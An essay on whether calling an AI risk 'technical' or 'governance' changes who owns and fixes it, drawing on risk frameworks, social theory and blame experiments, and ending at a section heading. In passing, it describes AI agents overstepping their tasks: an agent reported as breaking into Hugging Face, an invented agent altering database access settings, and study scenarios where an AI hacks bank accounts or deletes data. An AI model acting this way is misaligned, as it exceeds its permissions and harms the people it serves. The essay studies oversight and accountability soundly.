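# How labelling an AI risk technical or governance affects who has to fix it

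## What the two labels mean and where they are applied

An AI risk is the possibility that developing or using an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers keep lists of these risks and the measures against them, often divided into technical and governance matters. Technical matters include how a model behaves, how secure its files are and which tests it passes. Governance matters include who approves a release, who monitors the system in use and who is told about a failure. Technical problems would presumably go to engineers and their budget, and governance problems to a compliance office, a board or a regulator. It is much less clear whether the label determines who gets the problem or only records a decision made for other reasons.

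A *technical label* places a risk, its cause or its remedy in the AI system or the infrastructure around it. A *governance label* places any of these in roles, decisions, procedures, incentives or rules. Many writers use "organisational" instead of "governance".

These two labels do not cover everything. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations, meaning measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, from 13 published frameworks. It puts 101 under "Technical & Security", which covers safeguards that secure a system or constrain a model, and 248 under "Governance & Oversight", which covers formal structures and policies for oversight and decisions. More than half are in other categories, which cover operational processes, such as testing, and transparency measures, such as incident reports. Anyone using only two labels has to assign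 all of these to one or the other, and two careful people may well assign them differently.

Human oversight, for example, has been given both labels. Saeri and colleagues count it as governance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists it beside content filtering among technical safeguards. Neither classification is wrong, because oversight involves both a reviewer whose role allows them to stop an AI system and the software that provides the alert and stop button they depend on.

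### Cause, remedy and actor

"Technical" and "governance" can each describe the cause of a risk, its remedy, or the party people expect to act, and one risk may get different labels for each. Suppose a model sometimes misreads an invoice and sends money to the wrong account. The cause is technical, but the company may decide that retraining would take too long and instead require a clerk to approve every payment above a set sum. That is a governance remedy, and the finance department has to carry it out, though it had no part in building the model. Conversely, if nobody has the job of closing accounts when staff leave, the cause lies in governance, but a script that closes idle accounts is a technical remedy, and the security engineers will run it.

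The chipmaker NVIDIA's safety policy has a sign-off rule of this sort, in which a property of the model determines whose approval is required. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, NVIDIA scores a model's risk from 1 to 5. A score of 4 requires a detailed assessment and approval from a business unit leader, and a score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tried to separate technical from nontechnical measures item by item. An appendix to its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures whose current revision dates from 2020, has a column headed "implemented by". An S means that a system typically carries out the measure by technical means, and an O means that a person in the organisation does so by nontechnical means. Some entries have both letters.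 Dual authorization, under which two people must approve an action, gets an S, presumably because software enforces it. Least privilege, the principle that users get only the access their work needs, gets an O. Disabling accounts gets an S as a general measure, but an O where the accounts belong to high-risk individuals. NIST calls these marks notional and leaves organisations free to implement a measure another way. An S also doesn't settle who is responsible for a measure, because a system cannot hold a duty and somebody still has to configure it and answer for it.

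Saeri and colleagues met the same gap while building their categories. They tried sorting measures by who designs, implements or enforces them, and separately by whether a measure acts on the model or on human behaviour. They then dropped the sorting by actor and combined elements of the split between model and people with the stages of a system's life. A measure's category therefore does not show who carries it out. Its name may not show this either, since they found that the party responsible for "red teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, varies between documents.

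### Where an owner comes in

The *owner* of a risk is the person or unit that must make sure somebody deals with it. Responsibility here means that duty to act. It is separate from blame, which concerns what has already happened, and from liability, which is a legal matter.

Owners are named most explicitly in a *risk register*, which lists each risk with its category, rating, planned remedy and owner. In the template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), category and owner are separate fields, and no rule derives one from the other. The category is meant for grouping entries and comparing registers from different departments. However, executives receive a grouped and ranked summary, which NIST expects them to use to allocate resources and delegate responsibilities to owners, so the category may still shape what they see when they make those decisions.

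A register can also omit the category, as does the one suggested for AI developers in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It has fields for the owner, the level of risk, several indicators and an action plan with resources. The paper proposes senior managers as owners and says the chief risk officer, who runs the process and challenges decisions, should own no risks. Owning a risk is also different from doing the work. NIST allows for a risk manager who monitors the remedy and an "action owner" for specific activities, so a new label could in principle move the work to another team without changing the risk's owner.

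A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangers of its most capable models it tracks, what it does about them and who decides. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A key part of these policies is the if-then commitment, under which the company applies stated safeguards if tests show that a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The owner, where the policy names one, is whoever has to approve the release or order the halt.

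The *EU AI Act*, in force since 2024, assigns duties by a party's position in the supply chain. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work. Neither term labels a risk as technical or governance. That distinction appears in the drafting of the Act's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which had separate working groups for technical and governance measures against systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

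A *post-mortem* is a written account of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change. If it says who is responsible for the changes, it does so in the recommendations. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission identified a failed joint and seal in a booster rocket as the physical cause, and listed management failures that had contributed. It recommended remedies for both: a new joint, and a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA redesigned the booster and opened the office, but the office lacked that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to that centre's director.

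Some organisations offer no remedy after an AI incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) applies the categories of Saeri and colleagues to real incident responses, and adds classes for denial and other defensive moves because the original categories did not cover them.

### One risk, entered twice

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, have acted outside their tasks in practice, as when OpenAI's broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The following example is invented. A company's agent is repairing faults in its billing software when it also changes the access settings of a customer database, which nobody asked it to do. An employee records this in the risk register as "agent takes actions outside its task". The risk's likelihood and impact are the same however the employee completes the entry.

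| Field | Written as a model-behaviour fault | Written as a failure of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Technical: model behaviour | Governance: human oversight |
| Remedy | Retrain the agent on tasks with stated limits; block commands that reach beyond the billing code | Require a supervisor's approval for any change beyond the billing code; give a deputy the power to stop the agent |
| Owner | Head of model engineering | Head of billing operations |
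| Budget line | Model development: computing time and engineers | Operations: supervisors' hours and training |
| Measure of success | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 test jobs include an action outside the task | Supervisors approve or refuse every such action before it takes effect |

Each version can meet its own target without solving the other's problem. The engineers could reach their target while nobody watches for the remaining cases, or the supervisors could catch every attempt while the agent strays as often as before. Campos and colleagues would put both measures in one entry. They distinguish key risk indicators, which are proxies for the size of a risk, from key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the remedies work, and they tie the required level of control to the level of risk. If one owner is responsible for both measures, the choice of category matters less.

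The company could also mix the columns by listing a technical cause, a supervisor's approval as the remedy, and the head of billing operations as the owner. That would be a sensible entry, but the category field has room for only one label. An analyst who classified the entry by its cause would count it as a technical risk with a non-technical owner, and so as evidence against a match between label and owner. Classifying it by its remedy would make it a governance risk, which matches its owner. Any study of the question has to decide in advance whether to classify risks by cause or by remedy.

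The example in the table assumes that the owner changes with the label, but a real company might give both versions to the same person.

### Three explanations for a match

Suppose that in a set of real risk registers, most technical entries belong to engineers and most governance entries belong to managers or lawyers. That pattern could have arisen in three different ways.

The label may decide who has to fix a problem, because whoever sorts incoming problems forwards an entry marked "model behaviour" to the model team, and the funding goes there too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made a related point about remedies. When investigators trace an accident only to a technical flaw and an individual's failure, organisations typically fix the part and retrain or replace the person. This was the judgement of experienced investigators, who had no comparison of similar accidents under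 different labels.

The team that finds a problem, or already owns it, may also choose the label, because it describes the problem in the terms of its own trade and with its own tools in mind. *What you find is not always what you fix*, a study based on interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden, offers some support for this. It found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy is already available, so the available remedy shapes the stated cause. The finding is not directly about owners, but a team that can only retrain models has an obvious reason to find a fault in the model.

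A third factor may also determine both the label and the owner, so that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. If only engineers can understand a fault, it will go to them and be labelled technical. A severe risk may go to the board and be labelled governance in the process. The prospect of a fine may bring in lawyers, who take over the entry and rewrite it.

Changing one thing at a time can distinguish these explanations. In the first test, people whose job is to assign owners read the invented entry, half of them at random with the technical wording and half with the governance wording. The event, the rating, the available staff and the legal position stay the same. If the two groups choose different owners, the label affects who is assigned. In the second test, the engineering team and the operations team each classify the same unlabelled incident. If each files it under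 its own heading, the owner determines the label. If neither change has any effect, but a higher severity rating or a new legal duty changes both the label and the owner, a third factor explains why they match.

More than one answer can be right. For example, a manager may call a problem technical because she wants someone else to handle it, but this works only if the label then changes who owns the problem. The test also fails if the label already names the actor, because a category called "matters for the board" will match the board by definition.

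Companies seldom run such trials on their own risk registers. The next best evidence is a register with a dated change history that shows whether the category or the owner changed first. The order alone does not rule out a third factor, because a company could respond to a regulator's letter by changing the category on Monday and the owner on Thursday. An analyst would also have to compare entries with similar severity, required expertise and legal exposure. A register seen only once, with both fields already filled in, cannot show whether the category determined the owner, the owner determined the category, or a third factor determined both.

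## Theories of why a category would move responsibility

Political scientists, sociologists and philosophers have offered several reasons why the description of a problem would affect who has to solve it. Most were not writing about AI. Some of their arguments instead imply that people choose a description to suit whoever they already have in mind to solve the problem.

### Stories about causes

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone observes that people put up with many bad conditions as fate. A condition becomes a political problem once people believe that human action causes it and could change it. Rival groups therefore promote different accounts of the cause. The account that prevails identifies who must stop, change course or pay, and it gives authority to whoever claims to know how to fix the problem.

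Stone sorts these accounts into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises. An accident is nobody's fault. When the cause is intentional, responsibility falls on people who knowingly did harm, such as cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. An inadvertent cause is the unforeseen result of a well-meant action. Stone includes carelessness in this kind, so responsibility falls on whoever should have taken more care. Mechanical causes involve things with no will that people design, program or train to produce certain results.

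AI systems fit the mechanical kind most easily, and that kind leaves it least clear who must act. In 2018, a human error sent people in Hawaii a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Blaming human error suggests that whoever trains and supervises the staff should act, while blaming the software suggests that whoever maintains the system should.

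If Stone's argument applies to AI risks, a new account of the cause will move the duty to act even if the event stays the same. The argument also suggests that the word "technical" alone is too coarse to do this. Nobody has a duty to act on a model fault that everyone regards as an accident, but the engineers do if the same fault is described as a failure to test.

Coverage of measles in two American newspapers offers a counterexample. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's types to it and finds that journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature, then as the result of ignorance or careless budget cuts, and finally as the work of people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associates inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional ones with conservatives. But policy moved the other way, with the federal government taking on more of the oversight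 and provision of vaccines. Perhaps officials believed a different story from the one in the papers. If so, the label that matters is the one budget holders use, and most people may be reading a different one.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make a similar argument about AI risk. They hold that shared visions of a technology's future steer agendas, funding and regulation, because each vision comes with assumptions about what the danger is and who can act on it. They compare three texts:

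- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, wants governments to build a global "off switch".
- The investor Marc Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to build without interference from regulators.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants affected communities to help direct research and to be able to refuse a system.

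Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same process in policy. A 2023 US executive order used amounts of computation, such as 10^26 operations, to trigger regulation. In their view, this reduced governance to technical containment and left out harms to workers and the economy. However, they read only one text for each group and acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Officials might also have chosen a computing threshold simply because computation is easy to count.

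*Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by policy committees in US states, gives a smaller example with the same difficulty. The committees reduced algorithmic bias to a requirement for model risk assessments, and their reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing the use of AI. Describing bias this way gives the work to people who can assess a model, and little to an agency that might decide not to buy one. But industry also had disproportionate weight among the contributors, which could explain both the description and the remedy.

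People may also choose their words with a responsible party already in mind. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combines interviews with an analysis of public and journalistic texts, identifies four challenges that lead people to choose one description of AI over another. One of them is attributing responsibility for its consequences to society. Someone who chooses a category for that reason has already judged who should act, even if the category later influences other people's judgements.

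### How experts draw the edge of their field

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied what scientists gain from separating science from non-science. He uses the term boundary-work for the way scientists credit their field with selected qualities that set it apart from a rival. He finds it likely when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and money from rivals within its ranks, or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work.

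Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who campaigned for public support of research. Tyndall called science practical and empirical when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science has all of these qualities and Tyndall's interests only guided which ones he mentioned.

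A 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences bears more directly on who must act. The Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication because it feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research. The panel separated basic university research from its technological uses and attributed most of the leakage to equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. On that view, controls on most scientific communication would make little sense. But when the panel argued for more research money, it stressed how much technology depends on basic science.

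An AI safety team that chose labels to suit its own interests would call a problem technical when the technical label brought computing time and authority, and organisational when the technical label brought blame or outside control. Researchers could test this by comparing how the same team describes similar problems when they come with a budget and when they come with a penalty. If the descriptions depend only on the facts, the incentive should make no difference.

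Drawing a boundary around a problem does not guarantee control of it. Tyndall advised the British Board of Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866 to 1882, and argued that the question needed more fundamental research. The engineers thought existing knowledge was enough. The engineers' advice prevailed, and Gieryn notes that they already held high civil office. In a company, too, the team that already controls a system may keep a problem however others label it. Gieryn's evidence also comes from public arguments, and staff may have less reason to word a category carefully in an internal register that few people read.

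### Many hands

In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argues that two usual answers, holding the person at the top responsible and holding everybody responsible, both distort the idea of responsibility. He would examine each person separately, asking whether their action or omission helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

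This method requires him to reject the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse works for one employee, it also works for every colleague who might have taken their place, and nobody is left to hold responsible.

How people describe an outcome also affects who is held responsible for it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that a general phrase such as "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill" may not lead to any individual, while a failure to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well is more likely to. By this reasoning, the important difference is between vague and precise descriptions, and "model behaviour" and "governance failure" are both vague. An entry such as "nobody reviewed the agent's access to the customer database" would be much easier to assign.

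In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability. One is many hands, and another is "bugs", where developers shrug off responsibility by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable. People may also use the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor, and companies may own software without accepting liability for it.

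By Nissenbaum's argument about bugs, a technical label may leave nobody with a duty to act if everyone accepts that software always has faults. This differs from the obvious prediction that the label would give engineers more responsibility. A risk register could provide evidence on this. If Nissenbaum is right, entries labelled as model faults should lack a named owner or a deadline more often than equally severe entries about human decisions.

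Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that claims that many hands create a shortage of responsibility are too quick and arise mainly from the method used to reach them. A responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, differs from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Sorting risks by category seems more likely to fragment responsibility than to create a void, with engineers responsible for a failed block, supervisors for a missed alert, and nobody for how the two combine.

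### Avoiding blame

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. He groups their methods into three strategies. In presentational strategies, officials offer excuses and favourable accounts of events. In agency strategies, they arrange who formally holds responsibility, for instance by delegating it. In policy strategies, they choose rules and ways of working that expose them to less blame.

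A label could serve any of these purposes. A manager might call an incident a glitch, file it under another department's heading, or adopt a checklist mainly so that staff can later show they followed it. To avoid blame, people may also refuse responsibility for a risk, since whoever accepts it will have to answer for it if something goes wrong. If Hood is right, labels will change most when people expect an incident or a fine, and each team will prefer the label that places responsibility elsewhere.

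This works only if naming one party reduces what people ask of the others. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper on lifestyle-related disease, argues that people tend to reason this way but shouldn't, because more than one party can be fully responsible for the same harm. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. The paper suggests that the habit comes from how people pick out causes. For example, they say that lightning caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen. They might similarly name a sudden software fault as the cause of a failure and not mention years of understaffing.

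An organisational explanation can spare the individuals who made the decisions from blame, just as calling a fault a "bug" can spare a developer. Thompson describes how the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals. Its report instead recommended changes to the practices and organisation of several US agencies. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

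### The case for the division

The simplest defence of the two categories is that technical and governance problems need different people. Engineers know how to retrain a model and can tell whether the change has damaged something else. Lawyers know what a regulator must be told and when, and managers can change a shift pattern or give a reviewer the power to stop a release. People also get better at work they do often. A category lets whoever sorts new problems send them to the right specialists without working out each time who knows what.

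On this view, it is reasonable for a problem's label to match its owner. The skill that the problem requires may determine both, which is one form of the third-factor explanation. Or the label may affect who gets the problem, but direct it to the right team. If this view is right, experienced staff who saw the facts without the category should choose the same owners, and mislabelled problems should soon be reassigned. Specialists should also solve problems in their own category faster or more cheaply than other teams would.

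A crude category that gives a risk one owner, even an imperfect one, could be better than a subtle analysis that divides it among several. With two owners, each can wait for the other to act or assume that the other already has. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible for something, probably nobody will do anything about it. He proposes appointing particular people or groups in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to hold responsible, even for a disaster with many contributors.

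Thompson's proposal does not support just any single owner, however, because he wants overseers who are both knowledgeable and independent. He admits that these aims conflict, since people often learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends there. A model team usually knows its model better than an outside committee does, but it has more to gain from the release and may be eager for it. Thompson would also create new offices for oversight, because he thinks adding it to the job descriptions of existing staff is not enough.

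One owner could also be responsible for the whole risk and free to pay for either technical or organisational measures. Responsibility would stay mostly clear, and the specialists would still do the work. The savings would depend on the difference in price between the two kinds of measures.

### Two failures and one budget

Suppose that every time an AI agent attempts something outside its task, staff receive a warning and a technical control should block the attempt. The control fails with probability 0.10, and staff miss the warning with probability 0.50. Harm follows only if both happen. If the failures are independent, its probability for each attempt is

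0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

Halving either the control's failures (0.05 × 0.50) or the missed warnings (0.10 × 0.25) brings the probability down to 0.025. If the technical improvement costs 500,000 euros and the improvement in staffing and training costs 100,000, an owner who may fund only technical work pays five times as much for the same reduction. Doing both would cost 600,000 euros and bring the probability down to 0.0125.

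These figures are invented. They illustrate the extra cost of a restricted budget but are not evidence that labels restrict budgets in practice. They also assume that each measure halves the failure it targets and leaves the other unchanged, but staff who trust a better control might be less attentive to warnings. If the prices were reversed, an owner limited to organisational work would overpay instead.

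The most doubtful assumption is that the control and the staff fail independently. A harmful command that looks like routine maintenance could get past both. The correct figure to use is then the probability that staff miss a warning *given that the control has failed*. Suppose this is 0.80, while staff still miss half of all warnings overall. The probability of harm rises to 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the value of training depends on which warnings it helps staff notice.

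| Situation | Harm at the start | After halving control failures (500,000 euros) | After halving missed warnings (100,000 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Correlated; training helps equally with all warnings | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Correlated; training helps only when the control has worked | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In the last row, staff miss half as many warnings as before, but the training prevents no harm because they still miss the ones that matter. The technical measure is then the better purchase despite its price. More generally, the technical measure removes half of the harm for 500,000 euros, or a tenth for every 100,000. Training is better value if it prevents more than a tenth of the misses that occur after the control has failed. The same threshold applies to the argument from skill. If engineers had to organise the training and did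 it badly, it would still be the better purchase as long as it prevented more than a tenth of those misses.

A third option is to make the two failures less likely to happen together, for example by showing staff information that the control does not use. If this made the failures independent again, the probability of harm would fall from 0.08 to 0.05, even if the control still failed on 10% of attempts and staff still missed half of all warnings. Neither team's failure rate would improve, so an owner judged only on that rate would have little reason to pay for the change.

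## Experiments on how wording changes whom people hold responsible

Experiments can test whether wording changes whom people hold responsible, because researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a description. Psychologists have run many such experiments on blame, several of them about AI, but they usually changed more than the wording and rarely asked participants who should fix the problem.

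### Discrimination by an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of reactions to unfair hiring. In one, 770 Americans read that a technology company hired almost no women because of its first round of screening. Half read that a self-learning algorithm did the screening, and half that a human resources specialist did. Participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the person, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

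The researchers attribute the gap to perceived motive. Readers thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and no significant gap remained once the analysis accounted for this. A first sample of 240 had shown no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers enlarged it, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. But five replications found gaps in the same direction, ranging from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations.

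In another of the studies, 225 men in the US and Canada read that rejected applicants were suing the company. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 67 when the specialist had, a gap of 0.61 standard deviations. Liability is closer to the question of who must act, since a liable company has to pay. However, the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination, which requires a prejudiced motive, so participants who doubted that software can have one were applying the law as the researchers had explained it.

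Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those asked about a biased program were less outraged than those asked about a biased colleague (6.2 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale), and the gap was wider among workers who said they knew more about AI. But those asked about the program and those asked about the colleague did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the company to replace the culprit, apologise, carry out an internal audit or try to hire more women. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a change in outrage means a change in what people want done.

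In all these comparisons, the facts changed along with the description, because a different agent did the discriminating. A technical or governance label can change while the event stays the same. Bigman and colleagues came closer to testing that kind of change when they described the same algorithm in two ways to 737 people. Half read that it was "just like a human being", with tastes of its own, and half read that it was a tool for computing scores. The first group thought the algorithm was more prejudiced, but average outrage was 52 out of 100 in both groups.

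Information about the people behind the software made more difference. On a seven-point scale, outrage was 5.8 among readers told that the algorithm's developer was a hostile workplace for women, and 5.0 among those told that it treated women well. The higher figure was about the same as for a human culprit. These readers received new information, not just new wording, but an entry headed "model behaviour" might leave out such information.

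### Drivers and their cars

How much people blame a machine also depends on whether a person shares control with it. Awad et al. (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a primary driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene, and either may be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, both for the human and for either the car or the company that designed it.

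When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher on blame than the machine. A machine in the primary role received a blame rating of 57 when its monitor was a human and 68 when its monitor was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

The human scored higher in all five studies of cases where both drivers erred, but the gap ranged from 2.6 to 17.5 points, so its direction is much better established than its size. The gap was under 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and it was smallest in the largest sample, of 2,000 people.

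Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faulty automated cars, and that federal rules might have to set the standard instead. The result also suggests that when an AI model and its human supervisor both fail, the supervisor's presence may draw blame away from the company that built the model. An investigator who shifted blame in this way would be inclined to describe the incident as a failure of supervision.

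Both sets of experiments predate 2025, and later work has not settled the question. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and a healthcare study in which people blamed the AI and the humans to a similar degree.

### AI agents and mock jurors

Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that blame depends on how much the AI system decides for itself. Their British and American participants read about a user whose AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, average blame was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Each group had just over 50 people.

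The researchers then added a governance failure to the technical one by introducing a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer a major cause in both versions. They held the user less responsible than in the earlier experiment, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Adding a governance explanation may therefore reduce the blame placed on another person without making the technical fault seem less important.

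The user also received less blame when the AI was described in more technical detail. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Of the AI results, this is the closest to showing an effect of technical wording. However, the two groups were recruited separately, with average ages of 45 and 38, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The comparison with and without a developer has the same weakness.

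People may also blame an AI system, which can neither pay for damage nor repair it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, its user and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check on both cases, 36% gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

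Three jurors who had begun with the same percentages redistributed the system's 15% very differently:

| Division of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| After: the company takes the system's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| After: every remaining share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| After: the victim and user take more, the company less | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

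In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the system, some of the system's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because the remaining shares grow when one party drops out. By the stricter standard of a proportional increase, the victim or user took on extra fault in 26 of 95 cases. No comparison group answered twice without the explanation, so some jurors may simply have reconsidered.

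If employees reason like these jurors, calling an incident the model's fault only postpones deciding who must act. That duty could then fall on the people who used the model or were harmed by its mistake, rather than on the company that deployed it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their findings to get the outcome they want. They taught a random two thirds of the jurors a legal rule with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. An on-screen calculator showed the effect of each percentage of fault. Few jurors moved a party across a threshold, and those who did offered a new argument about the case without mentioning the rule or the money.

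This is some evidence against the idea that people choose a description to suit its consequences. But the jurors had nothing to gain, unlike a manager whose own budget is at stake. Their explanations also suggest that asking people why they chose a category may not reveal whether they considered who would pay.

### Framing outside AI

An incident report can describe a single malfunction or the conditions that made malfunctions likely. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a similar contrast in television news, between "episodic" stories about particular events or people and "thematic" stories about general conditions. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he argues that episodic coverage leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible for national problems and obscures what political leaders did or failed to do. In his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment,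 as summarised by Springer and Harwood (2015), viewers of thematic stories blamed causes such as failed government programmes or the economy, whereas stories about particular poor people made viewers more likely to hold the poor responsible.

By analogy, a report about one agent's mistake would direct attention to the agent or its engineers, and a report about a year of such mistakes would direct it to management. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, give reasons to be careful with this analogy: Iyengar used real broadcasts, so his versions differed in much more than their framing, and the results varied widely between comparisons. The evidence that changing whom people hold responsible then changes their support for policies was mostly correlational.

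More tightly controlled experiments, in which the only change was from a group to a named individual, found that people wanted to give the individual more help. Ostfeld and Mutz proposed that resemblance explains the conflicting results. In their experiment on immigration policy, white Americans who read about an identified victim became more supportive of helping victims if that person was much like them, and less supportive otherwise. Engineers might likewise be more forgiving when an incident report is about another engineer, though none of these experiments tested that.

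Support for one remedy can also depend on which others are offered. Of 101 people who could choose only whether to adopt a carbon tax, 70% adopted it. Of 100 who could also enrol households in a green electricity plan by default, a much cheaper measure, 55% adopted the tax, although they could choose both. Offering a default for retirement savings did not reduce support for the tax, so a cheap measure seems to reduce support only when it addresses the same problem.

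The effect persisted even among alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held positions with influence over policy. Their support for the tax was 76% when they were asked about it first and 59% when they were asked about the default first. But in a further experiment with the general public, support recovered after people learned how little the default would achieve. Stating in a risk register how much of a risk each remedy removes might help in the same way. Without that information, a cheap software patch could weaken support for hiring supervisors, or a short training course could weaken support for rebuilding the model, whether the risk is labelled technical or governance.

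The way an accident report is written can also change the actions its readers propose. In one experiment, what readers wanted to do about the problems depended strongly on whether they saw a linear account of the accident, an account of the wider system, or several stories that did not add up to a single one. Proposed actions are much closer than blame ratings to what a risk register records, but they still do not specify an owner.

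### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether managers, engineers or regulators assign the same AI risk to different people when it is labelled technical rather than governance. Most participants in the existing experiments are members of the public who judge blame in an invented story. Someone assigning a risk at work also has to consider who has the skills and time, whose budget can cover the work, and who will object. They may blame a software supplier entirely and still give the repair to their own staff.

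In the missing experiment, people who assign risks at work would read about incidents with two contributing causes, such as an agent that strayed from its task and a change that nobody had to approve. Every version would state both causes in the same words and differ only in the category field, which would be marked technical, marked governance or left blank. The blank version would show whom people assign the incident to without a label, and so which of the two labels changes their choice.

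Participants would choose an owner for the risk from a fixed list of staff, divide 100,000 euros between retraining the model and paying for supervision, and set a deadline. The owner and the budget need separate questions because a head of engineering could own the risk and still spend the money on supervisors. The study should also include enough engineers, managers and regulators to analyse each group separately, since the Norwegian results suggest that technical knowledge changes how people react.

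Suppose that 60% of participants would choose an engineering owner under the technical label and 45% under the governance label. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed under each label is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

If each person judged twelve different incidents, four under each label and four with the field blank, about 43 people from each profession would be enough. No one would see the same incident twice, so the purpose would be hard to guess. The incidents would have to vary, because the gap in the car experiments depended heavily on the story.

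These choices would still be hypothetical. A company could run a more realistic version on its own risk register for six months. One employee would label each new risk technical or governance, and for a random half of the risks, software would hide the label from whoever assigns the owner. Nobody would see a false label, and the company could restore the hidden ones afterwards. If technical risks went to engineers and governance risks to managers just as often when the label was hidden, seeing it would have made no difference to who was assigned the risk.

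## How risk registers and taxonomies sort problems

Companies seldom publish their internal risk registers, but standards bodies, governments and researchers publish many lists of AI risks and remedies. These lists show how these groups sort problems and whether they assign each category an owner, but not whether a label would lead a manager to choose a different team.

### How researchers sorted 831 remedies

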